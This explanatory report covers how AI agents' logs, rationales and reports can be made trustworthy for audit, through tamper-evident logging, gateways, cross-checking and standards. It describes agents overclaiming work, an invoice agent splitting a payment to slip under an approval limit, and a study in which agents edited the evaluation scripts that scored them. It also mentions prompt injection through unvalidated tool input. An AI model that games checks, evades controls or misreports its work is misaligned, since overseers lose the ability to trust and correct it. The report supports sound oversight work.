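# Designing AI Agents Whose Action Records Are Faithful Enough to Audit

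## What an agent's record contains and what an audit asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, handle orders and keep accounts. An agent's work leaves records, including logs of its actions, its written reasons for them, its reports of the result and the approvals people gave along the way. Anyone checking afterwards whether the agent did its job properly and within the rules has to work largely from those records.

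An audit is a formal version of that inquiry, in which someone who did not do the work examines the evidence for it and reaches a conclusion. Auditors of human work have always had to use records kept by the people they audit, and their profession has rules for doing so. Agents make this harder because the model that takes an action usually also writes the explanation of the action and the account of how it turned out, and it can write a fluent account of work it never did.

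A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that passes on its tool calls and returns the results. When the model requests a file, the harness opens it, returns the contents and, in most set-ups, records the action in a log. That record doesn't depend on the model mentioning the file again.

### The record of one payment

An agent's action record is everything an organisation keeps about the agent's work. For example, a firm might require a manager to approve any payment above €25,000. An accounts clerk tells an agent to pay the supplier invoices due that week, and one is for €48,200. The agent opens the invoice, finds the matching purchase order, asks a manager for approval, receives it and submits the payment to the bank. The action record then has five parts.

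| Part | Who writes it | What it contains for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The harness, or another system such as the payment software | Tool calls and results with their times: invoice opened 13:40, purchase order fetched 13:41, approval requested 13:43, €48,200 submitted 14:05, bank reference returned 14:05 |
| Reasoning trace | The model, before it acts or answers | Working text: the amount matches the order; it is above €25,000; a manager has to approve |
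| Rationale | The model, for a reader | A note on the payment: "Matches purchase order, due Friday" |
| Final report | The model, at the end of the task | "Paid €48,200 to the supplier after checking the order and obtaining approval" |
| Approval trail | The approval software, from the manager's click and usually a summary by the agent | The manager's name, the time (14:02), the decision, and the summary on the manager's screen |

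The reasoning trace and the rationale can look alike. The trace, also called a chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts, and it may influence what the model does next. A rationale is a reason the agent states for somebody to read. An agent can copy its rationale from its trace or write one that has little to do with the trace.

The model writes three of the five parts and influences the other two. The manager's approval at 14:02 was based on a summary the agent wrote. The execution log contains each tool call as the model composed it, so if the payment tool has a field for the approver's name, the agent fills it in. The log is then good evidence that the agent submitted a payment with the manager's name in it, but it is not evidence that the manager approved anything.

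### Four properties an audit needs

An auditor can rely on this record only if it is accurate, complete, unaltered and tied to the right actor. The invoice record can fail any of these requirements.

Accuracy means that the record matches what happened. Suppose the agent adds to its final report that it checked the invoice against the delivery note, but the log contains no call that opened a delivery note. This is an overclaim, a statement that credits the agent with work its own log shows it did not do. The payment may still be proper, but the firm now wrongly believes that someone confirmed the goods had arrived.

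A record is complete if it includes everything that bears on the audit's question. Suppose the agent first submits the full €48,200 without approval, and the payment software refuses it. The agent then pays the supplier in two payments of €24,100, each below the limit that requires a manager's approval. If the harness logs only successful payments, every entry is true, but the two payments look routine because the refusal is missing. Omissions are harder to catch than overclaims because an auditor can read a false sentence and doubt it, but she needs a second record, such as the bank's, to notice a missing entry.

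Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since the system wrote it. Suppose the manager approved the payment at 14:20, fifteen minutes after the money left, and the system recorded that time correctly. Overnight, somebody with write access to the approval database changes it to 14:02, so the approval now appears to precede the payment. Hash chains, which link each log entry to the one before it by a cryptographic fingerprint, can make such a change detectable.

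Attribution ties each action to the person or program that took it. If the agent works under the clerk's login, the bank and the ledger both show that the clerk paid the supplier, and an auditor cannot tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. Attribution deserves a separate heading from accuracy because better reporting by the agent would not correct the wrong name. The firm has to give the agent its own credentials.

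### What the agent did and why it did it

An agent's record can be faithful in two senses, which people often confuse. A report is faithful if it matches what the agent did, and a rationale or reasoning trace is faithful if it matches what caused the action.

An agent's record can report an action accurately and still give an unfaithful rationale for it. Suppose the agent pays an invoice on Tuesday and gives the Friday due date as its reason. The invoice is due on Friday, but the supplier's email also asked for payment on Tuesday to avoid a stop on deliveries, and without that request the agent would have waited until Thursday. The record describes every detail of the payment correctly, but the rationale is unfaithful because the due date is not why the agent paid on Tuesday.

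An auditor can check the report against the log, the bank statement or the goods in the warehouse. The auditor has nothing similar to check the rationale against, because no harness logs the cause of a model's choice. Instead, an investigator has to remove the line from the email, run the agent again several times (because a model's output varies from run to run) and see whether the payment date changes. This test requires the same model, instructions and inputs, which the firm may no longer have.

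How much the agent's reason matters depends on the audit. An auditor can establish whether a manager approved the payment beforehand without knowing the agent's reasons. But to judge the two payments of €24,100, the auditor needs to know why there were two. They are innocent if the supplier asked for two instalments, but if the agent split the sum to get under the limit, it worked around the firm's controls, and the firm should expect it to do so again.

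### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper, distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it generates and keeps evidence complete and trustworthy enough for an auditor to reach such a finding, and gives the auditor access to it. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, comparing that with the policy and deciding who or what was responsible. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This matters largely because a firm can commission an audit after a complaint arrives, but the evidence will exist only if the system's builder arranged beforehand for it to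 be recorded and kept.

Nian and colleagues write an audit's outcome as a verdict with five slots, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy π, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. For the invoice, s is the payment of €48,200, and c includes the request for approval and any refused attempt before it. The policy π is the €25,000 rule. The chain r runs from the clerk through the agent to the payment tool, with the manager as approver, and σ is whatever stops or exposes later changes to the log. Each slot depends on its own condition. Nian and colleagues call these conditions action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity, and argue that an audit needs all five.

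Attribution and integrity carry over directly from the four properties above. Completeness corresponds roughly to the conditions for s and c, which require the record to include the action in enough detail to reconstruct it, along with the retries, refusals, approvals and handovers around it. Accuracy has no separate counterpart. The paper's measure of "record fidelity" concerns whether enough fields survive to reconstruct an action, not whether the values in those fields are true. That gap may be tolerable in a log that the harness writes, but it is most of the problem in a final report that the agent writes.

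Besides compliance and violation, policy checkability allows a third finding, that the record leaves the matter undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition, which they concede is not deep, about when this happens. If deciding a policy π requires a certain field, and that field is absent from every step in the record L that could bear on the policy, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning undecidable. Suppose the invoice firm's approval software records the manager's name but not the time of approval. Because the rule requires approval before payment, the firm could log ten thousand payments in detail and still be unable to show that it followed the rule for even one payment above €25,000.

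The proposition covers only what the paper calls structural policies, which are rules a machine can check against recorded fields. "Pay only for goods the firm needed" is not such a rule. The verdict also doesn't include the agent's reason for paying, so this kind of audit can judge compliance even if every rationale is worthless.

To answer other questions, an auditor needs a record of what happened before the payment. If the invoice agent starts splitting payments in March, having never done so in February, the auditor will want to know what changed. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a trail that links technical events to people's decisions. It would show which model version was running, with which instructions and settings, and who approved the change and on what conditions. In their invented example, a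 bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to establish which model version, prompt templates and settings were live at the time and who had authorised them. The researchers write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. On this view, if someone edits the invoice agent's instructions on Monday, the record of Tuesday's payment should include that edit.

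### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the basic rule that a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that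 led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Two further articles cover log retention. Article 19, as reproduced by the legal advisers activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, puts the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Both duties apply only to logs under the provider's or deployer's own control. An agent may run on one company's model inside another company's harness and act through a third company's payment software, and neither article requires anyone to combine the three companies' logs.

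This falls well short of the four properties. Article 12 does not require that logs be protected against later changes, or that an agent's reasons or reports be true. Six months is also short for an annual audit. A firm that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted January's by the time its auditors examined the year's payments the following February, though the phrase about an appropriate period may oblige it to keep them longer.

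Some commentators read more into Article 12 of the EU AI Act. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a forum post by the developer of a tool for verifying agents' logs, argues that a log matters only when an outsider has to judge it, and that the outsider must then be able to check it without trusting the operator. An auditor would want that, but the wording of Article 12 does not support the post's claim that the Act is really asking for it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* has more support in the text. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient under the article where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures there lie in delegation and oversight. Since Article 12 ties logging to the deployer's monitoring, a regulator could adopt that reading, though none is yet required to.

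Harmonised standards, technical specifications whose use gives a system a presumption of compliance, may eventually settle such points. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. On 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The legislators said they delayed the rules because standards and national supervisory authorities were late. They did not change the wording of Articles 12,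 19 and 26. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The invoice agent would probably be exempt even then, because paying a supplier is not among the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. It includes agents that filter job applications or score a person's creditworthiness.

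### What auditing standards require

The company's external auditors will ask about the payment whether or not the agent counts as high-risk. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the standard on evidence, AS 1105. Many other countries use ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Both standards are titled *Audit Evidence* and cover audits of financial statements. Neither makes special provision for language models, but both have strict rules for information that the company produced, which includes an agent's log of payments.

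Both standards require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Under AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Information from inside the company is also generally more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

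Under these rules, the best evidence that €48,200 left the account is a statement the auditor gets directly from the bank. The harness's log is internal, so its reliability depends largely on the controls over it. The agent's final report is also internal, and it comes from the agent whose work is being audited. It probably most resembles what the standards call inquiry, the questions auditors put to a company's staff. Under AS 1105, inquiry alone is not sufficient to support a conclusion that a control works. By analogy, an auditor who reads an agent's statement that it obtained approval still needs to check the approval trail.

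The most important audit rule for agents covers information produced by the company under audit. AS 1105 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of this information, or the company's controls over them, and to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. ISA 500 also requires evidence of accuracy and completeness when circumstances make it necessary. To test accuracy, the auditor picks an entry in the log and looks for the matching line on the bank statement. To test completeness, she starts from the bank statement and looks for the entry in the log, because reading the log alone can't reveal a payment that is missing from it. The explanatory material in ISA 500 gives a similar example, in which an auditor who tests payments for authorisation gets less reliable results if the set of payments she samples from is incomplete.

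An amendment to AS 1105, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers electronic documents that a company receives from outside and then gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the company got the documents and how it kept them, and must either test whether the company modified them or test the controls over their handling. This includes a supplier's invoice that an agent downloaded, renamed and filed, or a bank confirmation that it saved, since both came from outside the company but reached the auditor through the agent.

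The standards offer less help with reasons. ISA 500 acknowledges that an auditor who asks about management's intentions may find little evidence to support the answer, and it suggests checking whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past. The equivalent for an agent would be a track record of how often the model's stated reason matches the true cause of an action, in cases where somebody knows that cause.

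Research provides some evidence of how far agents' records can be trusted, and each kind of study can establish something different. Engineering work on logs can show that a later change to an entry would be detected, but not that the entry was true when the system wrote it. Experiments are the main source of evidence on whether agents report their reasons faithfully, because a researcher who plants the cause of an action knows what a faithful rationale would have to mention. Experiments with planted failures can also measure how often agents report falsely, but only on tasks the researcher designed. Transcripts of real work give a better idea of how often reports and logs disagree in practice, but they miss anything that left no trace. Incident reports can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happened, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common it is. Studies of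 human reviewers can help show whether a recorded approval means that the reviewer looked at anything. Trials of training and checking methods can measure whether those methods make agents' reports more faithful, or false reports easier to catch, under the conditions of the trial.

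## What system design can and cannot guarantee about a log

The execution log depends less on the model's honesty than the other four parts of an agent's record do, because the harness writes it. But anyone with write access to the log can change it. Cryptographers worked out in the 1990s how to make such changes detectable, and developers of agent systems have largely reused their methods. These methods protect an entry once the harness has recorded it, but they cannot ensure that the entry is true or supply entries for actions the harness did not capture. To address those gaps, a firm has to control the routes by which its agent can act and compare the log with records that somebody else keeps.

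### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice for agent logs, gives a fingerprint of 32 bytes. The same text always has the same fingerprint, changing one character changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A hash chain computes each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

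hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain needs a fixed starting value h₀. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" as h₀.

Suppose the invoice agent tried to pay €48,200 without approval, was refused, and then paid it in two halves. The harness logged this in four entries. Somebody who wants the payments to look routine changes entry 2 from a refusal to a balance check. The table shows the effect, using invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

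| Entry | Text | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for €48,200 opened | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | "Payment of €48,200 refused", now "Account balance checked" | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | Payment of €24,100 submitted | 5f20 | e6b1 |
| 4 | Payment of €24,100 submitted | d83c | 19fa |

An auditor who replays the chain finds a match at entry 1 and a mismatch at entry 2. Entries 3 and 4 also fail, although nobody changed their text, because each fingerprint is an input to the next. The forger can hide the mismatch at entry 2 by replacing a94b with 03d8, but then she also has to replace the fingerprints of entries 3 and 4. The chain is then consistent again, and only an auditor who already knows that the last fingerprint used to be d83c can detect the forgery.

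*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a small open-source library of the same name by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 chains, and verification caught every change. Nakrani points out that this follows from the construction, so the test mainly shows that the code works. The timing results are more useful. Recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, and replaying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, which is negligible beside the time a model needs to choose an action. The library has no defence against somebody who recomputes the whole chain, as the forger did here.

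### Keys that the agent never holds

The forger could rebuild the chain because anyone can compute a hash. Creating a digital signature requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the harness signs each entry, a forger without the private key can rewrite the text and recompute the hashes but cannot sign the new version.

The harness then has to keep its signing key where the agent cannot reach it. Coding agents usually have a command line, so they might open a key file stored on the same machine. An outsider might also reach the key through the agent. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it, which can let an instruction hidden in a web page or an email run commands on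 the machine. The scan examined code and did not attack running systems, and only 134 findings fell in its highest confidence tier, so 617 is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. The findings are still a good reason not to store a signing key on the same machine as an agent.

Keeping the log on a machine separate from the agent's is safer. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a separate service decides whether the agent may make each tool call and adds the decision to a hash-chained log. The agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the rules.

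Signed entries also let software check some of an agent's claims. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for each tool call, with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. If the invoice agent falsely claims to have opened a delivery note, the software finds no matching receipt. If the agent reports five search results where the receipt has three, the software flags the difference. It also flags receipts for calls that the agent's account leaves out.

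However, an intruder who takes over the logging machine at three in the afternoon can steal its current key, and with an ordinary key he could re-sign the whole day's entries. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to limit the damage, which *EmLog* (2017) summarises. The machine regularly replaces its key using a one-way function, kₜ₊₁ = F(kₜ), and erases the old one. The intruder cannot feasibly compute the function backwards, so he cannot use the three o'clock key to forge the morning's entries. A trusted verifier keeps a copy of the first key, derives all the later ones from it and checks every entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used a similar method to build logs whose earlier entries an intruder could not read, or alter without detection. Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, because the intruder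 holds the key that authenticates them.

If an intruder deletes every entry after two o'clock, changing keys won't reveal the deletion, because the remaining entries are all genuine. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes one remedy, a combined authentication code that covers all the entries so far and no longer matches if somebody shortens the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a fast system of this type designed to prevent such truncation. An accidental crash can also erase a machine's latest entries, so an intruder can delete some and then crash the machine to make the loss look accidental.

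### Merkle trees and outside anchors

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to replay the chain, which is awkward if the firm wants to prove one payment to a supplier without disclosing all its other payments. A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing each entry into a fingerprint, then hashing the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains, the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the firm supplies the entry and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The supplier hashes upwards and compares the result with the root. Each level halves the number of fingerprints, and about 20 halvings reduce a million to one, so the proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

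The supplier needs the genuine root, just as the auditor of the four-entry log needed to know d83c. Anchoring meets this need by depositing the latest fingerprint with a party the log's operator does not control, such as a timestamping service, a public append-only log or a blockchain. If the firm anchors d83c on Monday evening, nobody can present the rebuilt chain as the original on Tuesday.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds these protections in layers and tests what each one adds. The recorder gathers each batch of 100 events into a Merkle tree with root Mₜ, links that root to the previous batch by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), and posts Rₜ on a blockchain. For the test, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two.

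| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten because no event follows the last one, so there is no later fingerprint to fail. The bottom row covers an operator who shows one history to a customer and another to an auditor. Each version is a valid chain, so only comparison with an outside anchor exposes the fraud. These results come from a single run on synthetic events, but they fit the pattern the mathematics predicts.

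The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. At that size, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a run with a thousand recorded events produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Anchoring events in larger batches costs less, but it gives an intruder longer to rewrite them before the next anchor. At one event per second, that window is 100 seconds for batches of 100 and about 17 minutes for batches of 1,000.

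Most firms will not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they see a case for a public blockchain mainly when two organisations in dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. An anchor contains only a fingerprint of the log, so it can't serve as a backup. If the firm loses the log, the anchor proves that the log existed but doesn't show what it contained.

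*aiAuthZ* reconciles a log that nobody can change with duties to delete personal data. It computes the log's chain from digests of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. After the retention period, the service erases the content and logs the erasure, and the chain still verifies.

### What a valid chain leaves open

None of these protections checks whether the entries are true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes something false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

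Records can mislead without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as its developers released it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps like this, some caused by invalid arguments, affected 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Everything in those records was true, but they showed no sign of a gap. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

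They then examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one, and the closest were three that kept an append-only log written by the framework itself. A language model made these judgements. A second model, from another vendor, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked other parts of the survey but not this one.

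Some actions never reach the logger. If the invoice agent normally pays through a logged tool but can also open a browser signed in to the bank, a payment made in the browser leaves no log entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

Adding more cryptography to a log cannot show that nothing was left out of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a firm claims that somebody approved every external email its agent sent in March. In one possible case, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and their signatures and hash chains verify equally well. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a sound rule has to answer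 "undecidable".

The claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails is easier to disprove than to support. A single email from the agent in the mail server's records disproves it if a complete approval record has no approval for that email, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email. The proof assumes that independent parties such as the mail server record accurately, which an auditor would have to check separately.

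### One gateway for every action

A firm can cut off unlogged routes by leaving the agent only one way to act. The agent gets no bank login, no mail password and no open internet connection. It sends each request to a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks the request against the firm's rules, logs it and carries it out. The invoice agent could still request a €48,200 payment without approval, but it could not make the payment through the browser.

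Security engineers have called such a component a reference monitor since the 1970s. They require that the programs it controls cannot alter it, that the system invokes it for every action, and that it is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is probably the hardest to meet for agents, because a command line offers many ways to reach the outside world. Dai and colleagues met it in their test environment by confining each run to a private network whose only exit was a logging program. In 84 runs, no connection got out by another route. A firm whose agent needs a browser, a mailbox and dozens of outside services would have many more routes to close off.

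The size requirement is a reason not to let a language model run the gateway. A model can usefully flag odd requests, but nobody can verify how it will respond to every input, so the logging and the hard limits belong in ordinary code. That code can be short. The recording and comparison system that Dai and colleagues built took about 230 lines, plus a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

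Checking each action beforehand adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway that examines every tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also signed and hash-chained its records. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks all reached Aegis as tool calls, so the results show that its checks work on the calls it receives, but not whether an agent could bypass it.

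Even if a gateway is well placed, outsiders must trust that the operator switched it on. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program it is running. An auditor could then confirm that an unmodified gateway handled the actions. An agent with a second route to the outside could still take actions that the gateway doesn't record.

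### Numbered entries and second records

A gateway can give each request a consecutive number before acting on it. If the log skips from 41 to 43, entry 42 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal a missing last entry, requests that never reached the gateway, or entries an operator deleted before renumbering the log. Numbers assigned by an outside party, such as a firm's bank, are better evidence because the firm cannot change them in the bank's records.

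The most informative check is to compare the log with a record kept by somebody else. In an invented case that Zhao uses for teaching, an agent's hash-chained, signed log for March passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the sender undecided until there is further evidence, such as a record of which program connected to the server. If the agent had had a separate account, the firm could have identified the sender at once.

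As with payments and bank statements, the comparison has to run both ways, to reveal invented entries as well as omissions.

Dai and colleagues measured how well this works for agents. They kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's records exposed all 28 falsified runs that had passed the hash-chain check. The researchers then fixed their comparison rules before applying them to 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The rules caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and never wrongly flagged an entry as invented in the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of the clean records, all because SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls.

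An earlier test, on another model's runs, had messier results. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals until the researchers exempted more types of harmless difference. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends a run's final tool output back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of it to compare with the record. A firm should expect to make similar adjustments at first.

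It also matters where the second record is made. In 14 further runs, the researchers had the harness change any failing test result to a passing one before the model or the log received it, so the ledger of messages also contained the false result. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result. For a payment, the equivalent record is the bank's own statement, because the harness could misreport the bank's reply in its messages.

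A firm that runs both the harness and the ledger could still falsify both. If the company that supplies the model keeps its own copy of each call, auditors can compare those copies with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte.

An auditor can check the log by comparison only for actions that also leave a trace elsewhere. A bank records payments and a mail server records emails, but no outside party knows whether the agent opened a purchase order on the firm's own disk. For such steps, the auditor depends on the harness and the operating system.

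### Test results that the agent can edit

When an agent writes software or trains a model, its record often includes a test score, and the program that produces the score may be in the same folder as the agent's work. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (March 2026) asked agents to improve three machine-learning systems, which predicted credit risk, recognised images and judged the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit any file in the workspace, including the evaluation script.

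In half of these runs, the agents changed the script that computed or reported the score, though nobody had told them to cheat. Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy that the agent could not reach, and successful tampering fell to zero. Their results show that attempts to tamper stopped working, although they write in their abstract that locking eliminated the attempts. An agent could still edit its copy of the script without affecting the score.

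Locking increased the median running time by 25–31% in these runs. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, locking together with a block on the test data added about 2%, so repeated evaluations while the agents worked caused much of the overhead. The tampering rate is weak evidence about current agents because the study used two small, old models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, in two agent designs. A rate of exactly one half could mean that one design edited the script every time and the other never did.

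The result on partial protection is more likely to carry over. Besides the natural runs, Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that both altered the evaluator and read the hidden test data. Locking the evaluator stopped the alterations but not the reads, and blocking access to the data did the reverse. Each attack succeeded every time unless the researchers had blocked it.

### Reconstructing a run without its log

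A log may be lost, or split among several firms whose agents worked together. Nian and colleagues describe experiments with implicit execution tracing, which gives each agent a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. Someone with the right keys can later use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each passage of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the correct agent.

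In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was correct in only 21.5–24.5% of cases. Other methods scored 0–4.2%, but a success rate below one in four is too low to hold any agent's operator responsible. The method must also be running before the text is generated. It identifies only authorship, so it could suggest which agent wrote the summary of the €48,200 payment but could not show whether a manager approved the payment.

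### Proposed formats at the IETF

A common format would help an auditor compare the records of an agent, a payment service and a bank. Several people have proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The logging and auditing formats described here are individual Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. According to Zhao, a separate international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026.

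The drafts differ most in whether anybody besides the operator holds evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies JSON records with fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. SHA-256 hashes link the records, and signatures are optional. If a firm omits the signatures and doesn't anchor the chain, anyone with write access can rebuild the log. The IETF draft AIVS (2026) describes a single file that a recipient can verify without contacting any server, but because the file contains its own proof, the recipient cannot tell from it whether an action is missing. The IETF draft on PALA-1 doesn't rely on an outside witness because it is meant for robots and other devices that cannot reach one.

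Other drafts separate the agent from the party that signs. In the IETF draft AGTP-LOG, the platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key the agent does not control. This prevents forgery by the agent, but not by the platform. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further and requires an independent custodian to check that the hash chain, order and sequence of the submitted records are intact. The custodian can detect a gap in the numbering, but not an action that the operator never numbered. The same limit applies to the IETF draft on the VAP Framework (2026), which aims for "provably complete" audit trails. At most, a trail can be provably complete for the actions that had to pass through a recording point.

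*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the proposal closest to comparing independent records. In this architecture, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their part of a transaction under a shared identifier. An independent auditing service signs the records and registers them in a public append-only log. In the invoice example, an auditor could use the identifier to match the clerk's instruction, the agent's request and the bank's transfer, instead of guessing from times and amounts. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if the outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

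Their effort has not yet gained formal backing. In May 2026 Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting to form a working group on the subject. The IETF has listed the request as "Declined" since 6 July.

A related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (now renamed AIMS), is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it. It deals mainly with how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, and it may still change. Its September 2026 version requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. According to Zhao, these include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor could therefore have a payment log with every required field and still be unable to tell whom the agent had paid.

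## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

An auditor who wants to know why the invoice agent paid on Tuesday can read only its reasoning trace and its rationale. Researchers cannot yet reliably identify the causes of a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so most experiments on reasoning either plant a cause and check whether the written reasoning mentions it, or alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

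### Planting a cue

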